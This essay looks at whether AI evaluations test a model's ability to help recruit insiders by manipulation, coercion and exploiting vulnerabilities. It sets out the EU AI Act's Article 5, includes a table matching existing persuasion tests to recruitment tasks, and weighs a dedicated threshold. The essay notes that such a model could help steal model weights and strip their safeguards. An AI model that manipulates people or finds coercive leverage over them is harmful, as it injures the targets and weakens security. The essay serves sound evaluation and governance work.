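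Article 5 of the AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI practices but does not require developers to test for them. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort someone's behaviour, if they seriously impair the person's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. It also forbids systems that cause or are likely to cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Companies that break these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

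This law defines "vulnerability" more narrowly than a recruiter would. Under the European Commission's guidelines on Article 5, heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation, but a grievance or loneliness does not, because anyone might experience those. Exploiting Marta's anger about her cancelled project would therefore be illegal under Article 5 only if the technique were manipulative or deceptive. An honest bribe probably wouldn't qualify, and it is unclear whether a truthful threat would, though ordinary criminal law already covers both. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and a hostile intelligence service is unlikely to obey it anyway.

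### How the tests compare with recruitment

These tests cover some of the six recruitment tasks much better than others. Part of the closest match is in Google DeepMind's hacking tests, which include reconnaissance and staying hidden.

| Task | Nearest test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the person and find facts about them | Reconnaissance, in Google DeepMind's hacking challenges | It tests research for a cyberattack, not research into someone's life |
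| Judge which facts amount to leverage | None | The whole task |
| Win trust | Changes of opinion after one conversation | Whether people confide in the model, and for how long |
| Obtain a harmful act | Donations, petitions and MakeMePay | The acts are harmless, or the target is a model |
| Avoid being reported | MakeMeSay, where the persuader loses if the other model guesses the word | The other model has nobody to report it to |

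None of these tests gives a model a file on someone and scores whether it finds the fact that would persuade them. They also don't cover the whole process, from choosing a person to asking them for something they shouldn't hand over. The closest work is academic, such as the CogManip benchmark, which uses simulated vulnerable users, but researchers there score the manipulation rather than the model's choice of which weakness to exploit.

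Coercion is left out for a different reason. Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation in a way that excludes it, and the definition in the EU's code doesn't mention it. A developer could run every test in the table, get good results, and still not know whether its model could search a stolen personnel file and pick the secret most useful for coercing an employee.

### Should insider recruitment have its own threshold?

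A single insider can do great damage. Aldrich Ames gave the KGB the names of nearly every CIA source in the Soviet Union. A C&M Software employee took a bribe of about $2,700 and helped thieves steal at least $100 million. Tests that average results over hundreds of volunteers are bound to miss this risk, because a recruiter needs only one susceptible person.

AI developers have a further reason to worry, since their own staff are obvious targets. Google DeepMind notes that someone who obtains a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards. A model that was good at recruiting insiders could therefore help someone steal another model and get around the precautions that depend on Google DeepMind's other thresholds. The extra security measures the company suggests for dangerous models include background checks and teams that look for insider threats.

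On the other hand, one insider rarely does damage on the scale the frameworks are meant to address. It would take about 2,000 thefts the size of the C&M one to reach $200 billion, roughly where OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins. A company could use a lower threshold, but it would have to explain why insider recruitment deserves one when ordinary fraud doesn't.

It is also unclear what a developer would do once a model crossed a threshold. Recruitment draws on abilities people want models to have, like summarising records and holding a friendly conversation, and training those away would ruin the model. That leaves banning the misuse, monitoring accounts for it, and perhaps checking who the users are, all of which developers can do without a threshold. Employers can do even more, by limiting what any one person can take and making it easy to report a suspicious approach.

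These defences have gaps, though. Account monitoring can't cover downloaded models and may miss a slow, friendly conversation. Employers' warnings don't stop everyone, as Figueiredo's phone trial showed. The sceptics are right that a threshold wouldn't close these gaps, but it might force a company to examine them before releasing a model.

The lack of an agreed measure seems the more serious objection. A threshold needs a number, and it isn't obvious what to measure. It could be how often a model identifies the right vulnerability, how many people it recruits per thousand approaches, or how much it saves a human recruiter. Google DeepMind has released the materials for its manipulation studies, which should help other laboratories produce comparable figures. But King reports that success in one subject area didn't predict success in another, so a score for investment advice can't replace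 one for recruitment.

We also don't know how trained human assessors would score on the same files. Until someone finds out, any threshold for recruitment would be a guess. Developers could still start testing without one by adding invented personnel files, including some in which the leverage is a secret, to the tests they already run. They could then publish the scores next to those of human assessors. But a company with no threshold can publish an alarming score and release the model anyway. Companies that have signed the EU's code would have less room to do that if they included recruitment in their tiers for harmful manipulation, because they would have committed to a limit before seeing the result.
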